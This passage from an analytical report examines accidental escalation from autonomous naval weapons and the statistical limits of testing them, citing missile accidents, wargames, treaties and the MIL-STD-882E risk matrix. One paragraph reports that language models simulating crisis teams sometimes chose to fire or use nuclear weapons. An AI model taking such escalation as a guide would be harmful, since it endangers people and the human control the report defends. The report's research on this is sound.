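Naval commanders are already under strong pressure to shoot first. CNAS argues that in naval missile warfare, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, and that a smaller navy could become the larger one within minutes by launching a surprise salvo. A captain who thinks an attack has begun may therefore fire before checking whether it was a mistake. Automated weapons could cut the time for checking from minutes to seconds.

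Two automated forces could also react to each other, as trading programs did in the flash crash. Suppose a drone boat swerves to avoid a floating log, and a rival's automatic gun classifies the swerve as an attack run and fires. The other drone boats in the first boat's group are programmed to fire on anything that attacks one of them, so they fire back. If each side's weapons respond within five seconds, the two sides could fire a dozen times between them in a minute, even though every program worked as its designers intended. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the dangers analysts fear from military AI.

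Either navy could stop this cycle by requiring an operator's approval before its boats fire on ships. It might lose some boats while the operator decided, but no sailors, so waiting would do less harm than on a crewed ship.

Intent is harder to judge when a vessel has no crew. A captain under attack from a drone boat cannot tell whether someone ordered the attack, a hacker caused it or the software failed. CNAS lists several facts that a rival could not readily verify about an uncrewed craft, including whether a person is controlling it, what rules it follows when threatened and which state operates it. If a shared fault made ten boats fire at once, the accident would look even more like a planned attack.

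A weapon that is hard to recall could discredit a government's apology for an accident by attacking again. Suppose a government telephones its rival at noon to explain that a sinking was a mistake, and at three o'clock one of its submerged craft, still out of contact, torpedoes a second ship. The rival would have little reason to believe the explanation. A crewed submarine can be out of contact too, but in a tense peacetime its captain might hesitate to attack without orders, while an autonomous craft would follow the instructions it left port with.

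### Two missiles launched by mistake

On 1 July 2016 a petty officer aboard the Taiwanese patrol ship *Chin Chiang* launched a supersonic anti-ship missile during a drill at the Zuoying naval base. According to the navy, he had put the fire-control system in combat mode instead of training mode, and his supervisor was absent. The missile flew about 75 kilometres toward mainland China until its radar seeker found a Taiwanese fishing boat. It passed through the boat without exploding, killing the captain and injuring three others.

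China demanded an explanation, and the matter went no further. That is weak evidence of restraint, because the missile stayed on Taiwan's side of the strait and hit a Taiwanese boat, so Beijing never had to decide whether it was under attack. The launch is better evidence of how an unintended engagement can begin. One person's error was enough to fire the missile, and its seeker attacked the first suitable object it found, although no one had chosen a target.

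India's accident in 2022 came closer to testing the later steps. On 9 March an Indian supersonic cruise missile crossed into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival, and landed near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. India admitted the launch a day later, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and expressed regret. Its air force later dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

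Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to strike back but held off because something about the flight seemed wrong. If so, people prevented a retaliatory strike by doubting what they saw, a step that an automated response would have skipped. Their decision was also easier because the missile was alone and unarmed, and the two countries were not in a crisis. India took two days to explain what had happened, and Pakistan might not have waited that long if there had been several missiles with live warheads.

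### What wargames have found

Real cases are rare, so researchers use wargames, in which players respond to an imagined crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study of AI and autonomous systems in conventional conflicts. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, which suggests that leaders might use automatic modes as a threat. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

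RAND describes the study as exploratory. A game like this can reveal a path to war that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how often real forces would take it. The result also partly reflects what the game's designers assumed about how the imaginary machines would behave.

A later game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), began with almost exactly the kind of accident this section considers. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a standoff near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group, which had a new AI defence system that could fire with or without human approval. The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats with 95–99% accuracy and others that its accuracy was 70–85%. They also varied how well the crew was trained.

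In the second half of the game, the president had switched the system on regardless of what the team recommended, and a destroyer opened fire on the militia boats and killed many of their crew. Some teams then learned that China had called for calm and withdrawn its boats from around the carrier group. Others learned that China had declared the seas around Taiwan to be its internal waters and was moving to control the airspace.

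China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on the rules the teams recommended for using the system. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, though the gap between the two accuracy levels was large. If real officials react in the same way, a lower error rate might not change when they allow a weapon to fire.

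The game cannot show how likely return fire is, because the players advised the side whose weapon had misfired. The researchers' aggressiveness score cannot be used instead, because it counts gathering intelligence and even preserving the status quo as aggressive.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three older OpenAI language models simulate the teams. The models' choices matched the experts' on about half or more of the possible actions, but the oldest model, GPT-3.5, was more willing than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. More recent work suggests that such results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson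 told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson write that Kenneth Payne, by contrast, found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations. Their own players wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu and at first had no set goals, but League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They ran each of their three versions only a few times. These games are about AI that advises leaders or stands in for them, so they bear on whether a war would spread, not on whether a drone boat would misfire. They also show how easily a wargame's rules can produce its result, which is a reason to be cautious about games with human players too.

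### The case for expecting restraint

Planners can argue that uncrewed craft make escalation less likely, because a state that loses one has no deaths to avenge. Two events in 2015 fit this argument. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

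Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for four teams and a similar plane with four people aboard, all of whom died, for the other three. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did.

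Seven games is a small number, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group 1 time in 35. The game left out the public pressure that elected leaders face, and no opposing team could react to the players' moves.

The best-known real test came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone that cost about $130 million near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that they might kill 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made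 a big difference. Lin-Greenberg notes that the United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

This supports the planners' argument, but less strongly than the outcome suggests. The United States came close to bombing Iran over a machine, and one person's late change of mind prevented it. Because Iran fired on purpose, the case also provides little evidence about whether a government would believe that an attack was an accident.

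More importantly, both the wargame and the 2019 case are about a state that loses a drone. When an autonomous weapon sinks a crewed ship, the state loses a crew instead, and in Lin-Greenberg's games every team that lost a crew wanted to strike back. His results are therefore good evidence that states are less likely to retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed ship, but they give no reason to expect restraint when an uncrewed ship kills another state's sailors.

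Navies might also send uncrewed craft on missions they would consider too risky for a crew. If this tripled the number of dangerous encounters but halved the chance that each one escalated, the total risk would rise by half.

Leaders can also disown an accident, as India did. Autonomy might make this easier, because a government can blame a software fault without admitting that its officers wanted to attack. A rival with similar weapons might well believe the explanation. But a government that ordered an attack could give the same excuse, and each use would make it less convincing.

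The planners' strongest evidence is that known accidents have seldom led to war. Iran did not go to war over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, and the United States did not attack Iraq over the *Stark*. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan island. The fighter's pilot died and China held the American crew for 11 days, but neither side fired. CNAS accepts that few major wars have begun through close encounters of this kind. *Machine Failing* cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three wars since 1816 that began because one side struck first out of fear of an imminent attack.

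The two notable exceptions at sea are the *Maine* and the Gulf of Tonkin. The *Maine*, an American battleship, exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 people. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States was at war with Spain about two months after the explosion. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably caused it. In both cases powerful people already wanted to fight, so the misreading may have affected when the war came more than whether it came.

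These exceptions also show why the record can understate the risk of escalation. People tend to remember an accident as an accident if it ends peacefully, but if it leads to war, they may remember it as the attack that started the war, and the truth may take decades to come out. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because historians can study near misses only in a world where none of them ended in a nuclear war that destroyed the historians and their archives. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it keeps accidents that navies settle quietly out of the record.

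A peaceful outcome can also obscure how close an incident came to escalating. Lin-Greenberg cites the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, when Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission and nearly triggered American strikes on Cuba's air defences. A simple count would record this as another incident that did not lead to war.

Even a perfect count would leave a lot of doubt. If there had been 20 comparable accidents and no wars, the chance of war per accident could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. That record would be compatible with the 0.12% chance implied by the invented values in the chain, but also with a chance a hundred times larger.

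Between nuclear-armed rivals, whether an accident at sea escalates to nuclear war may depend less on AI than on whether each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists AI accidents and speed among the risks but argues that stability will fundamentally depend on this ability. A government confident that it could retaliate after a first strike can wait for an explanation of the accident. This should reduce the danger of nuclear war more than the danger of a limited naval war.

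### Agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks. It required their ships to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents. According to CNAS, the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less serious but did not end them, and Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones in the 1980s.

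The United States and China have a weaker set of rules. They signed a memorandum on safe air and sea encounters in 2014, and both accept the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and manoeuvres that Pacific navies adopted the same year. Chinese warships have still risked collisions with American ones since then. CNAS adds that China tends to treat military telephone links as a reward for good relations, so they may not work when relations are worst. The two militaries do still talk, and have held a three-day meeting on air and maritime safety in Qingdao, China (Sim, *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*).

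Most of these rules assume that a ship has a crew. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting a lookout at all times, and others do not cover uncrewed vessels at all, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it, and the drone crashed. CNAS (2024) notes that the first two actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

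Shugart proposes extending the existing rules so that, among other measures, uncrewed craft would have radio frequencies on which crewed ships could reach them, neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors, and a state could signal that it had lost control of a craft. A captain who received this signal before or just after a collision would have a reason not to treat the collision as an attack. The signal would work only if the rival believed it, and an attacker could send it falsely.

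CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested such measures in a tabletop exercise about a future crisis in the South China Sea, with large uncrewed fleets on both sides. The participants included experts from AI companies, governments and armed forces, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* by Founders Pledge, a charity that runs the fund that paid for the project. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused. Shugart reasons that the United States would probably program its craft to behave safely anyway, so it would give up little, and at least one side's craft would be predictable. The exercise gathered expert judgement and did not measure how many accidents the rules would prevent. Shugart also expects that one or both sides might set the rules aside in a full crisis, when nearly all of the risk arises in the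 example above.

A new understanding between the United States and China concerns human involvement instead of safe distances. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what they had agreed in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He used "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and gave three versions:

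- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are Bessent's words, not the text of an agreement. The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones, and he did not define "major" or "involved". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

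Read literally, the understanding would do much more to stop a machine from starting a large operation by itself than to prevent accidents. An unsupervised drone boat that sank a patrol ship by mistake would break the first version but perhaps not the other two, because a single engagement is hardly a major operation. If an operator had been watching the boat and failed to stop it in time, the sinking might break none of them, because a human would have been involved.

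## What testing can show about very small probabilities

A navy can directly test only the first of the four values in the escalation chain, which is how often a weapon attacks something it should not. Testers can present the weapon with harmless contacts and count its mistakes. This works well for common errors. If a weapon attacked 1 harmless ship in 100, a few hundred trials would very probably reveal it. But a test with 1,000 contacts could not distinguish an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a billion, because it would probably produce no mistakes in either case.

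### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon correctly holds its fire in n independent trials, and its true error rate is p. The chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

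p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to the invented fleet from earlier, whose 20 ships meet 200,000 contacts a year.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time for the fleet to meet that many contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 13 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 weeks |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 3 years |
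| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 15 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 15,000 years |

That fleet needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 200,000 to limit wrong engagements to one a year. To demonstrate that rate, its weapons would have to classify three years' worth of harmless contacts without a mistake.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true error rate could be far lower. Planners can fairly object that a demanding test would therefore reject many good weapons. A weapon with a true error rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without an error. A weapon would need a true rate of about one in 58 million to have a 95% chance of passing. Testers could allow one error, but they would then need about 4.7 million trials to support the same bound.

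### Thirty days without a mechanic

Congress has set a numerical test for American uncrewed ships, but it concerns their machinery. The defence act for 2021 required the Navy to run engine systems for 720 hours, or 30 days, without repair or maintenance before developing large uncrewed vessels. Six industry teams had passed by the end of 2024, according to *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024), a release from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships.

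Congress repealed that requirement in December 2025 and replaced it with a similar one, according to the Congressional Research Service. Contracts to build medium or large uncrewed surface vessels must now include a 720-hour demonstration, on land or at sea, of the main propulsion system or the electrical system. The wording "any of the following" appears to allow a test of only one. The Navy may not accept a vessel until its Secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded.

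If each hour counts as a trial, one successful 30-day run puts an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/720, or about 0.4% per hour. An engine with that failure rate would break down on 95% of 30-day voyages, so a single run cannot rule out a very poor engine. Pooling all six runs would lower the bound to 0.07% per hour, which still allows a 39% chance of a breakdown within 30 days. But pooling is valid only for engines of the same design, and the teams tested different models from three manufacturers.

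NAVSEA concluded that the propulsion systems were mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days. The test runs alone only weakly support this conclusion. Much stronger evidence comes from other ships, which engines from the same families have powered for years.

The runs provide no evidence about targeting, because an engine in a test building does not have to distinguish civilian ships from warships. A separate part of the 2021 act, U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), addressed other systems. It required the Navy to certify that critical subsystems, including autonomous navigation and the tracking and avoidance of contacts, had worked in a realistic form. Before the Navy fitted offensive weapons, the Secretary of Defense had to explain in detail how the vessel would comply with the law of armed conflict. The section did not set a maximum error rate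 for identifying targets.

In May 2026 the U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven companies to demonstrate medium uncrewed vessels. It had asked for ships that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). Such a voyage takes 100 hours, so completing one without a failure gives an upper bound of 3% per hour on the failure rate. *Prototype Warfare* argues that a long voyage demonstrates engineering, while repeated exercises with other ships would show how commanders can use the vessel when communications degrade.

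*Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Navy announced plans in September to order 30 of these vessels, ten from each of three companies. If ten vessels of one design each ran for 3,000 hours a year without a breakdown, the upper bound for that design would fall to 1 in 10,000 per hour after a year. A fleet in service produces evidence much faster than a trial, but only after the Navy has accepted the risk.

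### Why software is harder to test than engines

Software fails because of mistakes that were in the design from the start, not because it wears out as an engine does. Chance comes in through the inputs from the outside world, one of which may eventually expose a mistake.

Two papers from 1993 established how little testing can show about software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, the kind of requirement that aircraft controls have to meet. Such a program would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

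Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers had removed faults from a program one at a time. After six fixes, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding just the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

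They found one exception that matters for weapons, which is that testing becomes feasible if a program makes few decisions and testers can run each one quickly. Three million simulated decisions at a tenth of a second each would take about three and a half days. A drone boat might make only a few firing decisions a year, so simulating enough of them need not take long. It is harder to make the simulated contacts realistic and to check that each answer is correct.

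Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. If an observer knows nothing in advance and then sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

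After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. The fleet in the example operates for 100,000 hours a year, so its chance of a year without a failure would be about 1%.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that testing brings diminishing returns. For one military command-and-control system, increasing total testing time almost 12-fold made the average time between failures 3.7 times longer. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

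These limits apply to extreme claims. According to both papers, testing can support modest ones. For example, 30,000 realistic trials without an error are good evidence that a weapon errs less than once in 10,000 decisions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the later international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

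### Why war breaks the assumptions

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Three million radar images of 3,000 ships amount to far fewer than three million independent trials, because software that recognises a ship once will probably recognise it again a second later. If the software always responds to the same ship in the same way, the test contains only 3,000 independent trials and supports a bound of only 1 in 1,000.

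Even a very large test can mislead if the weapon later meets conditions that the test did not cover. Suppose a weapon passes three million trials, but 1% of the contacts it meets in war are of a kind the trials did not include, such as fishing boats with improvised armour or ferries that have switched off their position broadcasts. The trials provide no direct evidence about this 1%. If the weapon wrongly attacked 1 in 1,000 of these contacts, its overall error rate would rise by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the bound from the test. The satellite-image experiments described earlier suggest that the increase could be much larger.

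Realistic trials reduce this gap. *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, calls realistic testing critical to understanding whether a new vessel can counter its adversaries. But a navy cannot run millions of trials with real ships, and it does not know which decoys an enemy is saving for a war.

Updates create a different problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. If 100 boats each meet 1,000 contacts a month and the navy changes their software every month, no version will face more than 100,000 contacts. Even a perfect record would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 33,000 on each version's probability of failure per contact. Evidence from earlier versions is still useful if engineers can show that a change was small and affected nothing else. That is much harder to show for a neural network, because retraining it on new images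 can change how it responds to old ones.

A navy could freeze the software to preserve the value of its tests, but it could not then correct faults or respond to an enemy's tricks. In a war it would probably update the software and rely on a less tested weapon.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

When testing cannot reach very low rates, engineers often calculate them from the failure rates of a system's parts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of an accident only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

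P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose engineers calculate that a weapon has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their calculation is flawed, and if it is, the true risk is 1 in 1,000:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the engineers' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the engineers' calculation is wrong, so a change that made the weapon ten times safer according to that calculation would hardly reduce the total.

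A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an analysis may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the arithmetic. For example, engineers analysing drone boats might wrongly assume that the boats fail independently, leave the fishing season out of their model of traffic in a strait, or confuse metres with feet. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

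A flawed calculation can overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that no weapon could ever pass, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed for unrelated reasons, both would be flawed only one time in a million. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 when both were flawed, the overall risk would fall to about two in a billion. Two teams that relied on the same traffic data would not get this benefit.

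The corrected figure is itself only as good as the guesses that go into it:

| Chance that the calculation is flawed | Overall risk if a flaw means a true risk of 1 in 1,000 | Overall risk if a flaw means a true risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91 million |

The results differ by a factor of about 900. A critic who quoted only the highest would be as selective as a planner who quoted one in a billion, but even the lowest is 11 times the engineers' own figure. The possibility of a flaw has much less effect on more modest claims. If the engineers had calculated a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, with the same consequences, would have raised it by less than 1%.

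### What other evidence can add

Engineers have several methods that can support a smaller upper bound on the risk than counting error-free trials can, but each requires an extra assumption.

Simulation can concentrate on rare events. Suppose a boat is most likely to attack a ferry in thick fog, when satellite navigation is lost and the ferry is far from its normal route. If each condition occurs in 1 encounter in 100 and they are unrelated, all three coincide once in a million encounters. Nearly every run of an ordinary simulation would test harmless conditions, so engineers can simulate only the dangerous combination and multiply the error rate they find by how often that combination occurs. After 3,000 runs without an error, they could conclude that the error rate in those conditions is below 1 in 1,000, and that those conditions add less than one in a billion to the overall risk per encounter.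 Random simulation would need three billion runs to support the same figure.

The multiplication depends on knowing how common the conditions are. If an enemy jammed satellite navigation in half of all encounters, the bound would be 50 times higher. The simulated fog and radar echoes would also have to resemble real ones closely enough to cause the same mistakes. Above all, the method cannot put an upper bound on the risk from combinations of conditions that nobody thought to simulate, although it is excellent for finding faults and comparing designs.

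The US Navy already accepts simulation as one kind of evidence. In a 2025 competition, which it later cancelled, it asked companies how far they had verified their vessels' performance through trials on the water, tests of real equipment with simulated inputs, computer models or analysis. It wanted vessels that could classify contacts under the international collision rules and keep operating safely without a link to their operators. The solicitation, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, did not specify how often the vessels could misclassify a contact.

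Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing a weapon needs. A navy that has used nearly the same close-in gun for decades has good reason to expect the next version to behave similarly. But the prior evidence must be strong to support a strong conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that testers who run a program for only 1,000 hours can expect it to last a million hours only if they essentially believed this before the test.

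A contractor's record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an observer starts with no knowledge and a company succeeds in all n of its projects, the estimated chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the chance of failure is 1 in 12. Even this estimate assumes the next project is similar to the others, which is doubtful if the first ten were radars and the next is a boat that chooses its own targets.

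Near misses provide data without anyone being hurt. A navy could run targeting software on crewed ships with the weapons disconnected and record each false alarm, meaning a harmless contact the software would have attacked. Suppose that, on average, one in 100 false alarms would get past the remaining safeguards. After 30,000 harmless contacts without a false alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would be 1 in 10,000, and the upper bound on the rate of wrong engagements would be one in a million.

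However, the 100-to-1 ratio would have to be estimated from accidents, which are too rare to give a good estimate, and the ratio could change in a war. The recordings would help only if the navy acted on them, and the US Army did not fully act on the results of its Patriot tests. Secrecy also limits the method, which is one argument for a shared repository of incidents.

Proofs can cover every possible input, which no number of trials can do. Engineers might prove, for example, that a boat's launcher will never receive a firing signal after its mission timer has expired. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. This usually means keeping the critical parts small and separate.

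In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that no real software was yet simple enough for proofs to give practically complete assurance. Proof methods have since improved a great deal, and in 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matched its specification. But Littlewood and Strigini's more basic objection still holds, because a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings. Nobody has an exact description of how every ferry looks on radar, so engineers cannot prove that a boat will recognise one. They can prove that the boat's timer works as specified, but not that every ship the boat attacks before the timer expires is hostile.

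Limits enforced while the weapon is running can make up for software that nobody fully trusts. A separate monitor could block any launch inside a marked shipping lane, regardless of the targeting software's output. Suppose 30,000 trials without an error show that the targeting software selects a harmless ship less than once in 10,000 contacts, and another 30,000 show that the monitor lets through fewer than 1 in 10,000 forbidden launches. If their failures are unrelated, the boat would attack a harmless ship in the lane less than once in 100 million contacts. Showing this by testing the whole boat would take 300 million trials.

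That figure depends on the failures being unrelated, which is hard to confirm. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and control a system by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures, although the system would be more than 300 times less reliable than its designers believed. Without independence, the boat's 60,000 trials support a bound of only 1 in 10,000. A monitor that uses different sensors and much simpler rules is more likely to fail independently than a second neural network trained on the same images.

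Under British guidelines for nuclear power, according to Littlewood and Strigini, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. A navy could apply the same limit to targeting software and use small magazines, timers and operators to reduce the risk further.

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim and a list of assumptions. For a drone boat, the main claim might be that it will not attack merchant ships in a named strait. Supporting claims would cover its sensors, its software, the local traffic and the people who supervise it.

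Writing the argument down does not lower the risk, and a long document can make a weak argument look strong. If a case depended on ten unrelated assumptions and engineers were 99% sure of each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was false. As a precaution, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. For the boat, this would give about a 10% chance of failure however well it had performed in trials. This is a worst case, because most false assumptions would do less harm. But a reviewer could see which assumptions contributed most to the figure, and the navy could test them or restrict the boat to waters where they were more likely to hold.

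## How approval procedures turn probabilities into decisions

Even a good safety case leaves some doubt, and an official still has to decide whether to field the weapon. The US military calls it risk acceptance when a named official formally agrees to tolerate a remaining hazard. An armed drone boat would normally go through a safety assessment under a technical standard and a review by weapon-safety specialists. If it selected its own targets, it might also need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

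### The risk matrix

The technical standard is MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. The Department of Defense requires developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow it. Engineers list the ways in which a system could cause a mishap and put each hazard in a severity category:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
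- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone at least a day of work, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

They also estimate how likely the mishap is during the life of one item, such as one boat. The standard describes the probability levels in words, and an appendix suggests numbers for them. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

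| Chance over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

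Under Pentagon acquisition rules, the level of risk determines who may accept it, and no level bars a weapon outright. The manager of a weapon programme may accept Low and Medium risks, an executive who oversees a group of programmes may accept Serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official may accept High risks. A representative of the people who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

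The "remote" level covers a thousandfold range. A catastrophic hazard with a chance just under 1 in 1,000 gets the same Serious rating as one with a chance of 1 in 1,000,000. In a fleet of 100 boats that fail independently, the larger risk would give a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe, and the smaller one a 0.01% chance. An official who sees only the word "Serious" cannot tell which of these risks the fleet carries. One defence of such a wide level is that engineers can seldom tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, so narrower levels would imply a precision they do not have.

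The severity scale has a similar problem, because its top category has no upper limit. The loss of an empty $10 million boat is catastrophic, and so is the sinking of a destroyer with 300 people aboard. The invented patrol boat and missile ship from earlier show the effect. Each year the boat had a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills ten people, and the ship a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of starting a fight that kills 100,000. Suppose each serves for 25 years:

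| | Chance over 25 years | Expected deaths a year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol boat | 22% | 0.1 | High |
| Missile ship | 1 in 40,000 | 0.1 | Serious |
| Missile ship, with a fight 100 times deadlier and 100 times less likely | 1 in 4 million | 0.1 | Medium |

The expected loss is the same in every row, but the rating falls as the possible catastrophe grows. In the last row, a programme manager could accept a small chance of ten million deaths without having to consult anyone more senior, though a sensible manager surely would. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices can rank hazards less accurately than chance when the rarest hazards are also the most severe.

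Ratings also depend on how engineers divide up the hazards. If ten separate faults each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of making a boat attack a ferry, an engineer could list them as ten Serious risks. Listed as one hazard, they would have a combined chance of about 1 in 200 and a High rating.

The matrix works better for the ordinary hazards that make up most of a safety assessment, such as battery fires and falling loads. Engineers have good data on these, and the worst outcome is not much worse than the typical one. The standard also requires a programme to record its hazards and name the person who accepts each risk, which helps even when the probabilities are rough.

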